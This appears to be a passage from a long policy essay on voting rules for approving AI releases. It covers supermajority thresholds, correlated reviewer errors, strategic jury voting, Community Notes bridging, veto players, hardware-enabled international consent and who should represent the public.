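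The reason is easiest to see with two issues and three equal groups. Each group's favourite package can be drawn as a point on a map, with the three points forming a triangle. For any package inside the triangle, someone can propose another that is closer to two of the corners, and the groups at those corners will prefer it. With ten issues and eleven groups, someone can similarly propose a package that ten of the eleven prefer.

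Voters' preferences are rarely arranged so awkwardly. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which a threshold of 64 percent is enough to ensure that one package can't lose, however many issues there are. That package is the mean voter's favourite, the average of what all the voters want. The threshold is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent, rounded up, where e is the base of natural logarithms.

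In a simplified version of the argument, each voter chooses the package closest to their own favourite. When the average package faces a rival, a straight line halfway between them divides the map, and the rival gets only the voters on its side. That side doesn't include the average, so if voters cluster around one centre and thin out steadily from it, that side can contain at most about 63 percent of them.

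The result holds if voters' favourite packages fill a region without gaps or inward dents, and if their density there is concave, roughly a single smooth hump. Caplin and Nalebuff first proved it in 1988 and later extended it to a wider class of distributions. It fails for the three equal groups at the corners of a triangle, where two thirds of the voters can always defeat the average package.

Crès and Ünver argue that ideology makes cycles less likely because it ties issues together. They cite research finding that two dimensions nearly always explain more than 80 percent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. In their own model, where ideology links the issues at random, the mean voter's package almost surely survives even under simple majority as the number of issues becomes very large. It isn't clear that AI fits the usual dimensions. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the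 Statement on Superintelligence, though they would be on opposite sides of most votes in Congress.

The 64 percent result supports setting the threshold for choosing among packages near two thirds, but it concerns stability, not safety. The average package may still be dangerous. Other packages may also be stable at the same threshold, in which case the one that stays depends on the default.

Party divisions can also violate its conditions. Suppose 70 of 100 members cluster around one package, 30 cluster around a stricter one, and nobody is in between. The average package would lose to the larger party's favourite by 70 votes to 30, a majority above 64 percent. A threshold of 75 percent would stop the larger party from winning alone, but would also prevent either party from replacing any compromise between the two positions, including one that turned out to be unsafe.

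## Whether broad agreement shows that a deployment is safe

A large vote for a release is strong evidence that it is safe if all the voters judged its safety independently and voted accordingly. The quota formula for technical panels assumes both. In practice, voters often rely on the same information, and some have a reason to vote yes despite their doubts, so a vote of 90 to 10 can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

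### When voters make the same mistake

Suppose two parties must both approve a release, and each wrongly approves 30 percent of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve a dangerous release 9 percent of the time. Now suppose that half the time they both adopt the conclusion of a single source, which is also wrong 30 percent of the time. In those cases the second approval adds nothing, and the joint rate of false approval becomes

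0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9% = 19.5%.

Adding veto holders does little about this. The table extends the example to more parties, on the assumption that each party and the shared source also reject 20 percent of safe releases.

| Parties that must all approve | Dangerous releases approved, unrelated errors | Dangerous releases approved, shared source half the time | Safe releases refused, shared source half the time |
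|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.1% | 44% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 15.0% | 55% |

The false approval rate can't fall below 15 percent, because that is how often the shared source misleads every party at once. After the first few parties, adding another veto holder mostly blocks safe releases.

The faith in large majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, a big enough majority is almost certain to be right. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that this conclusion survives some dependence between votes, provided the average correlation is low enough. Correlation here runs from 0, for unrelated votes, to 1, for votes that always match. If n equally accurate voters have an average correlation of ρ, the share of them who are right varies as much as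 it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a chamber of 101 is worth about nine independent voters by this measure, and a million people are worth ten.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. People who never communicate will still tend to err together if they saw the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a jury with shared evidence grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and no number of jurors can raise it further. Likewise, many people reading the same report can correct one another's misreadings, but not errors in the report itself.

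Legislators voting on an AI release would rely largely on the developer's account of its safety, because they have no laboratories and the developer knows the model best. In a vote on OpenAI's Astra model, for example, they would have relied on OpenAI's account of its own tests. Legislators also take cues from party leaders and the few colleagues who specialise in a subject, so 62 yes votes from one party may reflect one person's judgment.

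A vote may add no evidence of safety if the legislators know only the developer's test results. Suppose the tests pass every safe model and one in ten dangerous models. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, a model that passes has 10 to 1 odds of being safe. Those odds stay the same whether 51 or 100 legislators vote yes. If a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false refusal, approval requires odds of at least 20 to 1, so even a unanimous vote would not justify it. A second test with the same error rates, but independent errors, would raise the odds to 100 to 1 if the model passed it too.

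Broad agreement can rest on false information even when the developer is honest. In 1964, the US Congress voted almost unanimously to authorise force in Vietnam, partly because of a reported second attack on American ships that never happened.

### Why a doubter may vote yes

Even voters with separate evidence may not vote the way that evidence suggests. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in 1998 for criminal juries that must be unanimous to convict. Approving a release under a consent rule is like convicting a defendant, because a single no vote blocks either one. Approving a dangerous model therefore corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

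Suppose six jurors all want the correct verdict, and a conviction requires all six votes. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror has a private impression that is right 70 percent of the time. One juror's impression is that the defendant is innocent. That juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other five all vote to convict.

If those five are voting on their own impressions, there are five signs of guilt and one of innocence. The sign of innocence cancels one sign of guilt, and the remaining four make the odds of guilt (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A juror who cares only about the truth should therefore vote to convict, even though their own impression is that the defendant is innocent.

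But if all the jurors reasoned this way, no one could learn anything from their votes. As with the hesitant developers in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, the stable outcome lies between always following one's own impression and always ignoring it. Jurors with an impression of guilt always vote to convict, and those with an impression of innocence vote to convict about 65 percent of the time.

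Such a jury convicts 19 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 48 percent of guilty ones. If four votes out of six were enough, jurors could vote on their impressions, and they would convict 7 percent of the innocent and acquit 26 percent of the guilty. The stricter rule is meant to protect the innocent, but it produces more errors of both kinds. In the model, the difference in acquittals of the guilty is larger for twelve jurors who are right 80 percent of the time and want to be 90 percent sure before they convict. Under unanimity, they convict 0.7 percent of the innocent and acquit 65 percent of the guilty. With a threshold of seven votes, they convict 0.4 percent of the innocent and acquit 2 percent of the guilty.

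If jurors are 70 percent accurate, the rate of wrongful conviction under a unanimity rule rises towards 23 percent as the jury grows, because each extra juror gives the others another reason to ignore their doubts.

A reviewer on a panel of veto holders could easily reason that an odd result in one test is probably noise if the other bodies have all cleared the model, and that the release is blocked anyway if one of them hasn't.

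### What juries did in the laboratory

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory with 48 people at Caltech and published the results in 2000. In each round the participants formed new groups of three or six, and each received a private hint that was right 70 percent of the time. They voted by secret ballot under a unanimity rule and earned 50 cents for a correct group decision and 5 cents for a wrong one.

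Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment at UCLA with groups that stayed together for 30 decisions. They also had some groups vote one at a time, with each member seeing the earlier votes. The hints were right 67 percent of the time, which barely changes the predictions.

| Groups of six under unanimity | Votes to convict against own hint | Innocent convicted | Guilty convicted |
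|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (70 percent hints) | 65% | 19% | 52% |
| New groups, secret ballot | 48% | 3% | 27% |
| Lasting groups, secret ballot | 52% | 1% | 27% |
| New groups, voting in turn | 62% | 13% | 38% |
| Lasting groups, voting in turn | 50% | 13% | 33% |

*For voting in turn, the first column covers only votes cast while conviction was still possible.*

As the theory predicts, people voted against their own hints, and they did so more often in groups of six than in groups of three (48 percent compared with 36 percent in the original experiment). The theory also predicts that wrongful convictions should rise from 14 percent in groups of three to 19 percent in groups of six, but in that experiment they fell from 19 to 3 percent.

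When all six members must vote to convict, a small drop in each member's chance of doing so greatly reduces the chance of conviction. In the theory, each member votes to convict an innocent defendant about 76 percent of the time, so all six do so about 19 percent of the time (0.76⁶). The members' actual voting frequencies imply a rate of about 61 percent each, which lowers the chance that all six vote to convict to about 5 percent (0.61⁶).

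Unanimity protected the innocent better than Feddersen and Pesendorfer feared, but groups of six let 73 percent of the guilty go. If guilt and innocence were equally common, these groups would have been right 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single person following one hint.

The samples are small. The 3 percent figure is one wrongful conviction in 34 cases, and Ali and colleagues did not test whether the differences between their treatments were statistically significant. The experimenters also gave everyone independent hints, so the results don't show what happens when people share an error. Still, the secret-ballot results for lasting groups are very close to the originals, despite different participants, software and years.

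Wrongful convictions rose to 13 percent when people voted in turn, which is the most worrying result for a consent rule. Ali and colleagues suspect that later voters copied earlier ones. A technical panel should probably have its members record their judgments before they see anyone else's. This is harder to do with legislators because constituents need to know how their representatives voted.

### Whether talking first helps

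Real jurors talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a non-binding straw poll to the model and reaches the opposite conclusion from Feddersen and Pesendorfer. If jurors would all want the same verdict given the same evidence, none of them has a reason to lie in the poll. Everyone then knows what the others saw, so a juror learns nothing more from being the deciding vote. Under fairly general conditions, honest voting is then stable and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

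Coughlan found a similar benefit when a split jury leads to a mistrial. A lone doubter then sends the case to another jury instead of freeing the defendant, so a juror risks less by voting on a doubt. A consent rule could likewise send a split decision to a fresh panel with new tests. That would suit discretionary deployments better than responsive ones, because a second review takes time.

The straw poll works only if the members want the same thing. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) give an example with three jurors that is easy to adapt to a release. Suppose three reviewers have each run a private test. Two are cautious and will approve only if all three tests look good. The third is enthusiastic and will approve if at least one does.

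Suppose all three must agree to the release, and the enthusiast's own test looks bad. The enthusiast's report can change the outcome only if both other tests look good. Two good tests out of three are enough for the enthusiast to support release but not for the others, so the enthusiast does better by hiding the bad result. Lying carries no risk, because an enthusiast who learns something alarming in the discussion can still veto the release.

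Under majority rule, lying can backfire. If all three reviewers are enthusiasts with bad results and one falsely reports a good result, the other two will be persuaded to approve a release that all three would oppose if they knew the facts, and the liar can't stop them alone. This risk matters only if reviewers are unsure of each other's preferences. If tests are right 80 percent of the time, an enthusiast in this example does best to be honest as long as each colleague has less than about a 64 percent chance of being cautious.

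Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that the problem with unanimity is general. Members who each hold a veto will share everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they always have the same preferences. Cross-partisan consent fails this condition if the two parties vote as blocs, because it then requires unanimity between two voters with different preferences, and everyone knows roughly what those preferences are. Coughlan had already shown that no voting rule guarantees full honesty when members know that their preferences differ.

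In these models, nobody can check what people say in discussion. Test results, however, leave records, so a law requiring developers and reviewers to hand over full logs, with penalties for omissions, would remove much of the opportunity to lie. In theory, discussion makes the exact voting threshold less important. *Deliberative Voting* finds that when members can talk first, the same outcomes are possible under simple majority and every supermajority short of unanimity. Members who have persuaded each other can all vote the same way, whatever the rule requires. But some outcomes may be more likely under one rule than another.

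### Requiring agreement from people who usually disagree

If shared error is the main weakness of a large vote, one remedy is to require agreement from people who tend to make different mistakes. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, has done this on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), the programme first used a majority rule to decide which notes were helpful. In March 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which publishes a note only if enough people with different points of view rate it helpful. Meta now uses a similar system.

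The algorithm doesn't ask anyone's party. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, placing people who usually agree close together and people who usually disagree far apart. In simplified form, it then models each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The last term accounts for the support a note gets because it suits one side. The helpfulness score measures the remaining support, and a note is published only if that score is high enough.

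Suppose 150 raters from one side and 50 from the other rate two notes. The first note gets helpful ratings from 140 people on the larger side and 5 on the smaller. The second gets them from 105 and 35. A simple count ranks the first note higher, by 145 to 140. But a rater halfway between the two sides would have about a 52 percent chance of finding the first note helpful, compared with 70 percent for the second. The bridging algorithm therefore ranks the second note higher, even though the larger side likes it less.

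There is evidence that this filter keeps out errors. *Community Notes* (2025) cites 2024 research by Allen and colleagues in which notes rated helpful also tended to be accurate, at least in some domains. That research covered notes on COVID-19 vaccines, which deeply divided Americans, and about 97 percent of the sampled notes were accurate. Bertani and colleagues conclude that the switch from majority rule also made moderation less polarized. X had told raters about the change in a banner on the rating page, so some may have adjusted how they rated. Legislators under a cross-partisan rule would also know the rule, and they might adjust in helpful ways, such as drafting with the other side in mind, or in unhelpful ones.

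The filter also keeps out most notes, with only about 10 percent published, according to *Community Notes*. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that this share has been broadly falling since May 2024. Publication is slow as well. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note. Raters then took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) warns that most of the misinformation may already have spread by the time a note has won agreement across enough different viewpoints. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which covers four years of data, calls the delay a "central caveat" of the system and lists political polarisation among its likely causes.

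Some unpublished notes are surely wrong or redundant, so the nine in ten that go unpublished shouldn't all be counted as false refusals. In the health sample, 87.9 percent of notes never got enough ratings for any verdict, so most went unpublished for lack of votes, and the two sides may never have disagreed. This problem comes more from the default of leaving notes unpublished than from bridging. A consent rule can avoid it by requiring the deciders to vote by a fixed date, which X can't require of volunteers.

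### From notes to AI releases

Community Notes is the best large-scale evidence that agreement across a political divide can be a good sign of accuracy. But an AI release differs from a note in several ways, most of which make the evidence weaker for AI.

Raters can usually check a note today by following its link to a statistic or a court record, but whether a model will help someone attack a power grid next year depends on things nobody has observed yet. Two opposed raters can also look up a fact separately, while two opposed parties deciding on a deployment would probably read the same safety report. *Community Notes* points out that bridging doesn't correct bias by omission, since raters can't approve a note that no volunteer has written. Similarly, both parties can sincerely approve a release that has a danger no tester looked for.

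The political divide may also be the wrong one to use. It works for notes because many errors in political fact-checking come from wanting one side to be right. Views on AI risk follow party lines much less closely, as the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence showed. A rule might do better to require agreement between people who disagree about AI itself, such as a developer's engineers and security researchers who expect the model to fail, because their errors would be more likely to differ.

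Mistakes also do less harm with notes than with AI deployments, because one missing note has a limited effect and X can take down a bad one. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how the algorithm keeps updating a note's status as ratings come in, so a published note can lose its helpful rating and disappear. The same kind of continuing review could apply to a closed model but not to published weights. Notes can also improve after a poor start. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies notes that go through several versions on the same post. Developers could likewise revise a release, for example by narrowing access, until both sides accept it.

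The benefit of requiring cross-partisan consent depends on what causes the mistakes. Suppose, as before, that each of two parties wrongly approves 30 percent of dangerous releases. In 10 percent of dangerous cases, the tests miss the danger and both parties approve. In the rest, the tests reveal the danger, but each party still approves 22 percent of the time for reasons of its own, such as a donor's interest or a wish to back its own president. If those reasons are unrelated, requiring both parties to agree cuts false approvals from 30 percent to about 14 percent. Nearly all the improvement comes from one party rejecting releases that the other approves for partisan reasons. Of the remaining 14 percentage points, 10 come from the tests. Halving the tests' miss rate would bring the total down to about 10 percent, and adding a third party that reads the same report could not bring it that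 low.

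## Who gets a vote or a veto

Adding a party to a consent rule changes the rule's error rate. If the new party holds a veto, adding it can also shrink the range of releases that everyone will accept, because each party has its own view of how far a release should go. How much the range shrinks depends on what the new party wants and on the default.

### Three parties on a line

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of veto holders, which he calls veto players, to compare systems of government. Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that change gets harder as the number of veto holders grows and as their views move further apart, but that adding one whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference.

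Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how widely a developer may release a model, from nobody to everyone. Party A's ideal level is 10, B's is 50 and C's is 80, and each party prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. Selected partners already have the model, so the current level is 30. It stays there unless the veto holders agree to change it.

B would accept any level between 30 and 70, and C would accept any level above 30. If only B and C hold vetoes, they can agree on any level between 30 and 70. If A and C hold the vetoes, they can't agree on any change, because A accepts only reductions and C accepts only increases. Giving B a veto too doesn't alter that, so in Tsebelis's terms A and C "absorb" B.

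The same thing happens when there are several issues. If A and C both prefer a proposal to the current arrangement, they are both on the proposal's side of a boundary drawn halfway between the two options. Anyone located between A and C is also on that side, and so prefers the proposal too.

The outcome depends as much on the default as on the parties' views. If nobody has the model yet, the default is 0 and all three parties want some release. A accepts any level below 20, B any level below 100, and C any level at all. They can therefore agree on any level below 20, and only A's veto limits the result.

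### A panel of five

Now suppose five parties decide on a release, the default is no release, and their views are as follows.

| Party | Ideal level | Accepts anything below |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists | 20 | 40 |
| Opposition party | 35 | 70 |
| Public representatives | 40 | 80 |
| Government | 60 | No limit |
| Developer | 90 | No limit |

*Invented positions, for illustration.*

If all five parties must agree, the release has to stay below 40, and four of the five vetoes have no effect on that limit. The limit rises to 70 if any four are enough, and to 80 if any three are. These rules are more flexible because they don't require any one party's consent. EU governments gained the same flexibility in 1987, when they gave up national vetoes over much single-market law.

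An absorbed veto holder can still be worth including. The opposition is in the middle on access but may want far more compensation for displaced workers than anyone else, in which case its veto would matter on that issue. Tsebelis's theory also assumes that the parties know what they want. A party with moderate views may notice a danger the others missed, which could change everyone's position.

Some vetoes add almost nothing on either count. Tsebelis points out that a French president's veto over government decrees matters only when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to different political camps. Similarly, requiring approval from both the White House and the Commerce Secretary would rarely stop a deployment that the White House alone would allow.

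Whoever drafts the proposal also has an advantage. If all five must agree and the developer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a level just under 40. The scientists will accept, though they barely prefer this to no release. If the scientists made the offer, they would propose 20, and everyone would accept that too. A panel that can only accept or reject a developer's plan therefore has less power than its vetoes suggest.

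### Protecting a minority without giving it a full veto

A panel of veto holders protects the groups that have a seat on it. Dong and colleagues ask how a larger body can protect minorities that have no seat. They identify three grounds for refusing consent to an option: too few people approve of it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

A fixed threshold covers only the first ground. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that meet four conditions. The rule must judge each option without regard to the others, treat all voters alike, treat two options alike if every voter values them equally, and never withdraw consent because an option gained a supporter. A rule that rejects a general release because a safer version is available must therefore break at least one condition, in practice the requirement to judge each option separately.

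The disapproval veto core gives a united group veto power in proportion to its size. Its serious flaw is that it can approve an option almost nobody likes if the opponents don't agree on what would be better. Doubling every group's veto power would fix this, but small groups would also get twice the veto power.

Their preferred rule, the *approval-weighted veto core*, compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who approve the option. Let S be the number of objectors, A the number of approvers, and b the share of all the options that every objector prefers to this one. If none of the objectors approves the option, they can block it when

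S/A > 1 − b.

In the earlier chamber, 62 members of party A approve all ten versions of a release and 38 members of party B approve none. The ratio S/A is 38/62, or about 0.61, so B can block any version if it prefers more than 39 percent of the options to that version. B can therefore block the six versions it likes least, compared with three under the disapproval veto core.

| Size of the united minority, out of 100 | Versions blocked by a 60 percent threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
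|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 49 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

*There are ten versions. The minority approves none of them and everyone else approves all of them.*

The approval-weighted rule always blocks an option that more than half the voters disapprove of. When there are few options, less opposition can be enough. If the only choices are release and no release, the formula implies that opponents can block a release once they number more than half of its supporters, so the rule amounts to a two-thirds threshold.

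Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets: rankings of AI-generated answers to ethical questions, synthetic elections, political surveys, preferences about who should receive a kidney, and moral choices for self-driving cars. The tradeoff is clearest in the results for two of them.

| Rule | Passed an option that most voters didn't approve | Passed an option that a minority should have been able to block |
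|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 of 319 AI cases, 0 of 60 kidney cases | 50 AI cases, 37 kidney cases |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 AI cases, 60 kidney cases | 0 and 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The zeros for the approval-weighted rule follow from its definition. The useful findings are that the other rules often fail on realistic preferences and that the approval-weighted rule still let through about as many options as a majority threshold.

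It didn't address the third ground for refusal, that a clearly better option exists. In 175 of the 319 AI cases, everyone approved at least one answer, but in most of those cases the rule also passed answers that some people rejected. Dong and colleagues can add a test that, whenever any options have unanimous approval, passes only those. This would be very restrictive for AI. If everyone accepted a trial with a few security teams, the test would forbid any wider release that even one voter opposed.

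The model's biggest omission is uncertainty about harm. It assumes that each voter knows how good or bad each option would be for them. With a new AI system, someone may oppose a release because an attack would harm them, or because they wrongly think an attack is likely. The rule gives both objections the same weight, though better evidence could resolve only the second. The model also assumes that people vote honestly.

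The result also depends on who writes the list of options. Suppose the developer adds ten reckless versions that party B ranks last. B can now block 12 of the 20 versions, but ten of those are the reckless ones, so it can block only two of the original ten, down from six. To prevent this, an independent body would have to draw up the list, or at least remove versions that nobody seriously intends to release.

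### Using a veto for something else

Theories of veto players assume that anyone with a veto will use it to further their own interests (Ganghof 2003). Those interests may have little to do with whether a deployment is safe.

**A veto holder can sell its consent.** Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to a developer, and a veto holder expects the release to cost the people it represents $100 million. If the developer pays those people $150 million, both sides may be better off. If an opposition party instead approves the release in return for an unrelated tax cut, the same people still bear the risk, and the party's vote is no longer evidence that the release is safe. Selling consent can also cause false refusals. If each of five veto holders demands $250 million, the total of $1.25 billion is more than the release is worth, so a release that all five think is safe doesn't happen.

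**An incumbent can block a rival.** A developer with a vote on other companies' models can gain customers by delaying one. It can insist on tests that only the largest companies can afford, without ever voting no. Developers are often the best judges of each other's work, so a consent rule should let them give evidence about a rival's model but not vote on it.

**An opposition can withhold consent to deny the government a success.** Franzmann and Schmitt (2016), in *How the Mechanism of Dynamic Representation Affects Policy Change and Stability*, note that political deadlock often occurs for no apparent reason, and they add party competition to the usual veto-player models. Tsebelis shows how much a party that always votes no can change a rule. In the panel of five, where any four can approve a release, the other four would all have to agree. The limit on the release would fall from 70 to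 40, even though the opposition would be content with anything below 70.

Staying away can have the same effect as voting no. If approval takes 60 votes in a 100-seat chamber and 20 members boycott the session, the release needs votes from 75 percent of those present. Basing the threshold on votes cast would remove this tactic, but the rule would then need a minimum attendance low enough that a boycott couldn't easily block the vote.

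Sahoo and colleagues would limit abuse of vetoes by allowing them only on predefined grounds, requiring collective decisions, and providing a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. Having to give reasons would probably deter the crudest refusals, but a party that wants to refuse can usually find a safety concern to cite. Their simulation doesn't test this, because it assumes a veto always works and produces exactly the intended level of restraint.

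### Whether developers should hold a veto

Requiring a developer's consent to release its own system is rarely controversial, since few people want to force a company to launch a product. The dispute is about whether a halt should also require the developer's consent.

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies should not have a veto. It says that a plan to prevent catastrophe "is no plan at all" if it fails when one chief executive refuses. The essay adds that even a chief executive who agreed couldn't deliver much, because investors might replace them, and another company would carry on if theirs stopped. Policymakers would need advice on chips, data centres and monitoring foreign compliance, but they could get it from independent experts.

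The natural objection to excluding developers is that decision-makers lose information. The people who trained a model know it better than anyone outside the company, and independent experts may not know what to ask. A regulator could misread a test and halt a harmless system, or miss a danger that an engineer on the project could have pointed out.

This argument supports hearing from developers but does little to justify giving them a veto. The company can testify, hand over its logs and appeal against a mistaken order without the power to cancel it. A veto would not make the company more candid either. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model of discussion before a vote, members who can block an unwelcome result have less reason to be honest. Independent experts need enough access to check what the company tells them, and employees who contradict the company need protection.

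### Consent between countries

An international agreement involves the same choice between giving particular parties vetoes and counting votes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers AI chips that would enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on training runs that haven't passed safety checks. A tamper-resistant processor in each chip would accept new rules only if enough parties had signed them cryptographically.

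With *named approvers*, a few major states or blocs would all have to sign. This protects each of them from rules aimed at it. But the veto applies to new restrictions, so the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the system can be. A veto over releases instead gives the most cautious party the final say.

With *weighted votes*, a state may have more votes than its neighbours but still too few to block a rule alone. If a rule needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 to block it, which is 31 when there are 100 votes and the threshold is 70. A state with 25 votes would have to worry that the others might collude against it, for example by passing a rule that slows down the chips it uses most or forces it to share its technology.

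Every major state would want the 31 votes needed to block a decision, but only three can have that many. Raising the threshold to 80 would lower the blocking share to 21 votes and make room for a fourth state. Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on being approvers in practice, whatever the rule is called. They think states might accept weaker protection if those states can't tell whom a future majority would target and fear that one country could become too powerful.

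A veto over rules can become a veto over nearly all AI computing if chips lock whenever they lack current rules. Aarne and Petrie propose such a lock to make everyone install updates. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, so an approver could refuse to renew them until the others met its demands. To prevent this, they suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. With only three approvers, however, two could still threaten to withhold an extension unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie also mention an argument for keeping the full veto, that AI development affects everyone and should perhaps continue only while all the major parties agree.

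Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed something close to that full veto in *d/acc* (2025). Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them non-military, all signed an authorisation every week. One authorisation would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured army or company. Buterin wanted it to be possible to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in a crisis. He calls it a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

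Covering every chip at once prevents the bodies from selling individual exemptions, but it lets each body demand more in return for its signature. It also means that one body's accidental failure to sign would shut down every chip. If each body independently failed to sign in 1 percent of weeks, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be about 79 percent. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would be about 1.5 percent, but two bodies would then have to withhold their signatures to stop a real danger. The scheme is also too blunt for approving individual deployments, since a shutdown would disable all models, including those that defenders rely on.

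In any such system, power lies with whoever holds the signing keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026) lists a set of representatives, a regulator and an escrow arrangement as possible holders. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs a chip that stops unless it receives fresh authorisation, but leaves open who should give it. He recommends splitting control of the keys among several independent parties to guard against theft. The split would also keep any one party from acting alone, as long as the parties really are independent.

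These systems may be a long way off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, including enforcement built into chips, are the least mature. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering. Both could be right, because countries have little reason to commit to a technology that isn't ready, and until they do, chipmakers have little reason to finish it. Countries could start by only checking compliance, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says is already possible for some agreements using existing hardware. They would then have to punish violations by other means, since the chips wouldn't prevent them.

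### Who speaks for the public

Multi-stakeholder consent usually includes the public, but the whole public can't sit on a panel, so someone has to represent it. The main candidates are elected politicians and *citizens' assemblies*, which are groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate before deciding.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for the second approach in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could within months produce a draft statement of what people want from AI and what it should never do. Participants would then improve the draft by deliberating online. National citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and finally a global assembly that could ratify or replace the result.

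She acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their views have their own biases. The companies running the consultation would also have an interest in its outcome. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas it was less biased than the standard version. That is modest evidence that public input can improve how a model behaves, but the participants didn't decide whether to release the model.

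Landemore expects the final document to have moral weight like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with no court to enforce it. Ignoring it would hurt a government's or company's reputation. The process would therefore be consultation, unless governments gave an assembly the legal power to refuse.

An assembly with that power would avoid some of the abuses described above. Its members don't face re-election, so they gain nothing by denying the government a success, and nobody can start lobbying them years in advance. But voters can't remove them for a bad decision, and the organisers who choose the expert witnesses may strongly influence the result. Elected politicians are easier to hold to account and are already in office when a decision comes up, but they have parties to obey and can trade their votes for concessions on other policies.

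High thresholds work poorly in small assemblies. Suppose 64 percent of the public supports a measure, the same share that agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence. If 100 people drawn at random from that public voted without changing their minds, the measure would have about a 30 percent chance of getting at least 67 votes, even though public support falls short of two thirds. Deliberation might move opinion in either direction, but the result would still depend partly on who was drawn. Dong and colleagues suggest that voting rules like theirs could help settle the matter if members still disagreed at the end.

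"The public" may also be too broad a group. Sahoo and colleagues would give binding power to the most exposed communities, partly because these communities know things about how military and surveillance systems work in practice that outside experts don't. A random sample of 100 people might include no one from these communities. Reserving seats would help, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify, and a large group with a small stake could still outvote a small group facing severe harm.

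Elected legislators are probably the better choice for deciding on individual releases, because a citizens' assembly takes time to recruit and inform, and a responsive deployment can't wait for that. An assembly could do more good beforehand by recommending how much risk to accept and how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. The threshold formulas depend on these value judgments. Legislators could depart from the recommendation in a particular case, but they would have to explain why.

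## What favouring the status quo costs

Any threshold above one half makes a release harder to approve than to refuse. This protects people who fear a dangerous deployment, but it also lets a minority that is content with the default decide for everyone.

### Equal treatment of release and refusal

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that only simple majority rule meets four conditions for choosing between two options. It always gives a result, even if only a tie. It counts all voters alike. It treats the two options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. If the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

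A 60 percent threshold breaks the third condition, which theorists call *neutrality*. Suppose 55 of 100 members support a release and 45 oppose it, so the release fails. If all 100 members switch sides, the release has 45 supporters and still fails.

The theorem doesn't prove that a fair rule must be neutral. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that supermajority rules still meet the condition of counting voters alike, because each member has one vote. But the political scientist Anthony McGann argues in *The tyranny of the super majority* (2002) that such a rule favours some voters in practice, because some like the default more than others do. In the example, 45 members can get their way against the other 55 only if the 45 prefer the default.

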